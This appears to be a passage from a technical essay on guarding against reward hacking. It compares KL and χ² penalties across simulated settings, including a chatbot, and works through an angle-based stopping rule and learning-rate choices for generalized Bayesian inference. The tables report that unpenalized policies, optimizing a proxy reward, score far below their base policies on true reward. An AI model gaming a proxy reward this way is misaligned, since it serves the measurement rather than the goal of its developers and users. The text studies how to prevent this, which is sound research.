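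They compared penalties in five settings: traffic, pandemic restrictions, insulin, a chatbot, and a small grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes. The chatbot's true reward was the score from a larger reward model. For a chatbot that gives single replies, penalties on actions and on occupancy are equivalent. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, in thousands for traffic and insulin.

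| Setting | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Every unpenalized policy scored far below its base policy, which supports the definition of reward hacking. For insulin, most of the improvement came from penalizing the states visited, since a KL penalty on states and actions reached −48.9. For the chatbot, the advantage of χ² over KL is small, at 0.13, which is less than the standard deviation of 0.27 across the KL runs.

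The experiments don't test whether an assumed correlation gives the right penalty weight. Laidlaw and colleagues tried a range of weights for each penalty, and the table shows the one with the highest true reward. For χ², the weights ran from σ_r down to 0.01σ_r, or to 0.0001σ_r for the chatbot. In theory, 0.01σ_r would be right only for a correlation of 0.99995. They found that χ² and occupancy penalties seemed to work over a wider range of weights than penalties on actions, so a poor guess at κ may do less harm with them.

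### Stopping at an angle

Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule depends on an assumed limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Each reward is a vector with one number for each reply. The replies' probabilities add up to one, so adding a constant to every number in a vector doesn't change how policies compare. We can therefore subtract each vector's average before measuring the angle.

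Let ψ be the largest possible angle between the two rewards, and let φ be the angle between the policy's next step and the proxy. The angle between the step and the true reward is at most φ + ψ. If this sum is at most 90°, the step can't lower the true reward. The developer can therefore calculate φ and stop when it exceeds 90° − ψ.

Suppose the three replies A, B and C have true rewards of 0, 2 and 1. After subtracting the averages, the proxy is (−1, 0, 1) and the true reward is (−1, 1, 0), which are 60 degrees apart. A developer who assumes ψ = 60° and optimizes the proxy first moves probability from A to C, exactly in the proxy's direction. By the time A's probability reaches zero, B has probability 0.3, C has 0.7, and the true reward has risen from 0.7 to 1.3. The next step would move probability from B to C. The developer stops because that step is 60 degrees from the proxy, and 60 +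 60 is more than 90. Continuing would raise the proxy reward from 1.7 to 2 but lower the true reward to 1.

With ψ = 20°, the developer would have continued to C. The right ψ is harder to know than a correlation. A correlation is also the cosine of an angle, but it weights each reply by its probability under the base policy, whereas ψ weights all replies equally, even those the base policy never produces. Choosing ψ might be manageable in a small simulation where people can specify plausible true rewards for every state. But most of the texts a chatbot could produce are gibberish, so the angle would mainly measure whether the two rewards agree about gibberish.

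### Coarsened posteriors

Statisticians can also choose the learning rate η from an assumed error. Miller and Dunson (2019), whose work McLatchie and colleagues discuss, proposed the *coarsened posterior*, which conditions on the model having produced data close to the observed data, rather than exactly those data as in ordinary Bayes. Raising the likelihood to a power approximates this posterior.

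The user supplies α, and the allowed distance between the model's data and the observed data follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/α nats. Data sets at distance D therefore get weight exp(−α·D), the probability that the allowed distance is larger than D.

In a normal model with variance 1, moving the sample average by m changes the distribution by m²/2 nats. The weight is then exp(−α·m²/2), which is the weight that a normal error with variance 1/α would have. So the observed average differs from the model's mean for two reasons: sampling, with variance 1/N, and this extra error, with variance 1/α. A generalized posterior treats the average as having variance 1/(ηN). Setting 1/(ηN) equal to 1/N + 1/α gives

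η = α / (α + N).

With α = 100, the extra error has a standard deviation of 0.1. For a flat prior, the results are:

| Observations N | η | Posterior standard deviation | Under ordinary Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.091 | 0.105 | 0.032 |
| 10,000 | 0.0099 | 0.1005 | 0.010 |

However many observations arrive, they never count for more than α, so the posterior never concentrates on a single value.

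In the earlier example where the model assumed a variance of 1 and the data had a variance of 4, the right η was 0.25 at every sample size. A coarsened posterior would give 0.25 only when N = 3α, because its formula assumes an error that more data can't average away. That assumption suits a case like a miscalibrated thermometer, where the user might know α from the manufacturer's tolerance or from how much similar thermometers have disagreed.

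An error that all raters share is also of this kind. Suppose that individual ratings of a reply have noise with variance 1, and the raters share an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5. Then α = 4, and a thousand ratings provide slightly less information than four ratings without the shared error. If true rewards have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy, the developer should multiply the average rating by about 0.8, even with unlimited ratings.

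In the earlier normal example, where each nat of divergence from the base policy did real harm of c, the best KL coefficient would be β = c/0.8 = 1.25c. Using repeated ratings alone would have given β = c. In this example, an assumed size for the shared error determines β if the developer also knows c and the error is independent of the true reward.

### A learning rate before any data

Most methods for choosing η start with a data set. In experimental design, the statistician needs η before collecting any data, because η affects which data to collect. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (Barlas, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) studies this problem.

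Bayesian experimental design normally chooses the experiment with the highest *expected information gain*, the average KL divergence from the posterior it would produce to the prior. If the model is wrong, this can waste experiments. Barlas and colleagues illustrate this with a search for two hidden objects using measurements of signal strength. When some measurements were corrupt, the standard method explored poorly and found neither object. Their version uses a generalized posterior both to choose each experiment and to learn from the result. It explored more widely and found both objects.

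The expected gain can't also be used to choose η. For a normal mean with prior variance 1 and one observation with assumed variance 1, their version of the gain is ½ log(1 + η). It rises from 0.09 nats at η = 0.2 to 0.35 at η = 1 and 0.90 at η = 5, so a search for the η with the highest gain would always pick the largest value. A policy developer who scores each strength by its proxy reward has the same problem.

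Barlas and colleagues therefore set η separately for each problem, using what they knew about it:

| Problem | Experiments | η | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 10 | 1 | The prior was far from the truth, so fast learning mattered |
| Drug concentration over time | 5 | 0.2 | In one test, half the measurements could be outliers |
| A person's preferences between baskets of goods | 10 | 0.6 | Good prior, but a fairly serious error in the model |
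| Finding two objects | 30 | 0.4 | Caution about errors, with enough experiments to learn slowly |

These reasons are sensible, but they support a direction more than a specific value. A 50% chance of outliers doesn't make 0.2 a better choice than 0.1 or 0.3. The coarsened formula would give a definite answer before the first experiment, since N can be the planned number of experiments. With 10 experiments and α = 10, it gives η = 0.5, but the statistician would still have to choose α.

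In the drug problem, a good choice of η depended on the loss. With η = 0.2 and a loss that gives less weight to surprising measurements, the new method often performed best when the model was wrong, though it learned too slowly when the model was right. With the same η and ordinary log-loss, its predictions under a wrong model got worse as it collected more data, and a larger η helped.

Barlas and colleagues tested other values of the learning rate η in every problem except the search for objects, where the computation took too long. They could compare the results because they had simulated the data and so knew the true process. In the preference problem, some values below 0.6 gave better predictions. They write that very few methods for choosing η suit experimental design, and that their approach would benefit from a method made for that purpose.
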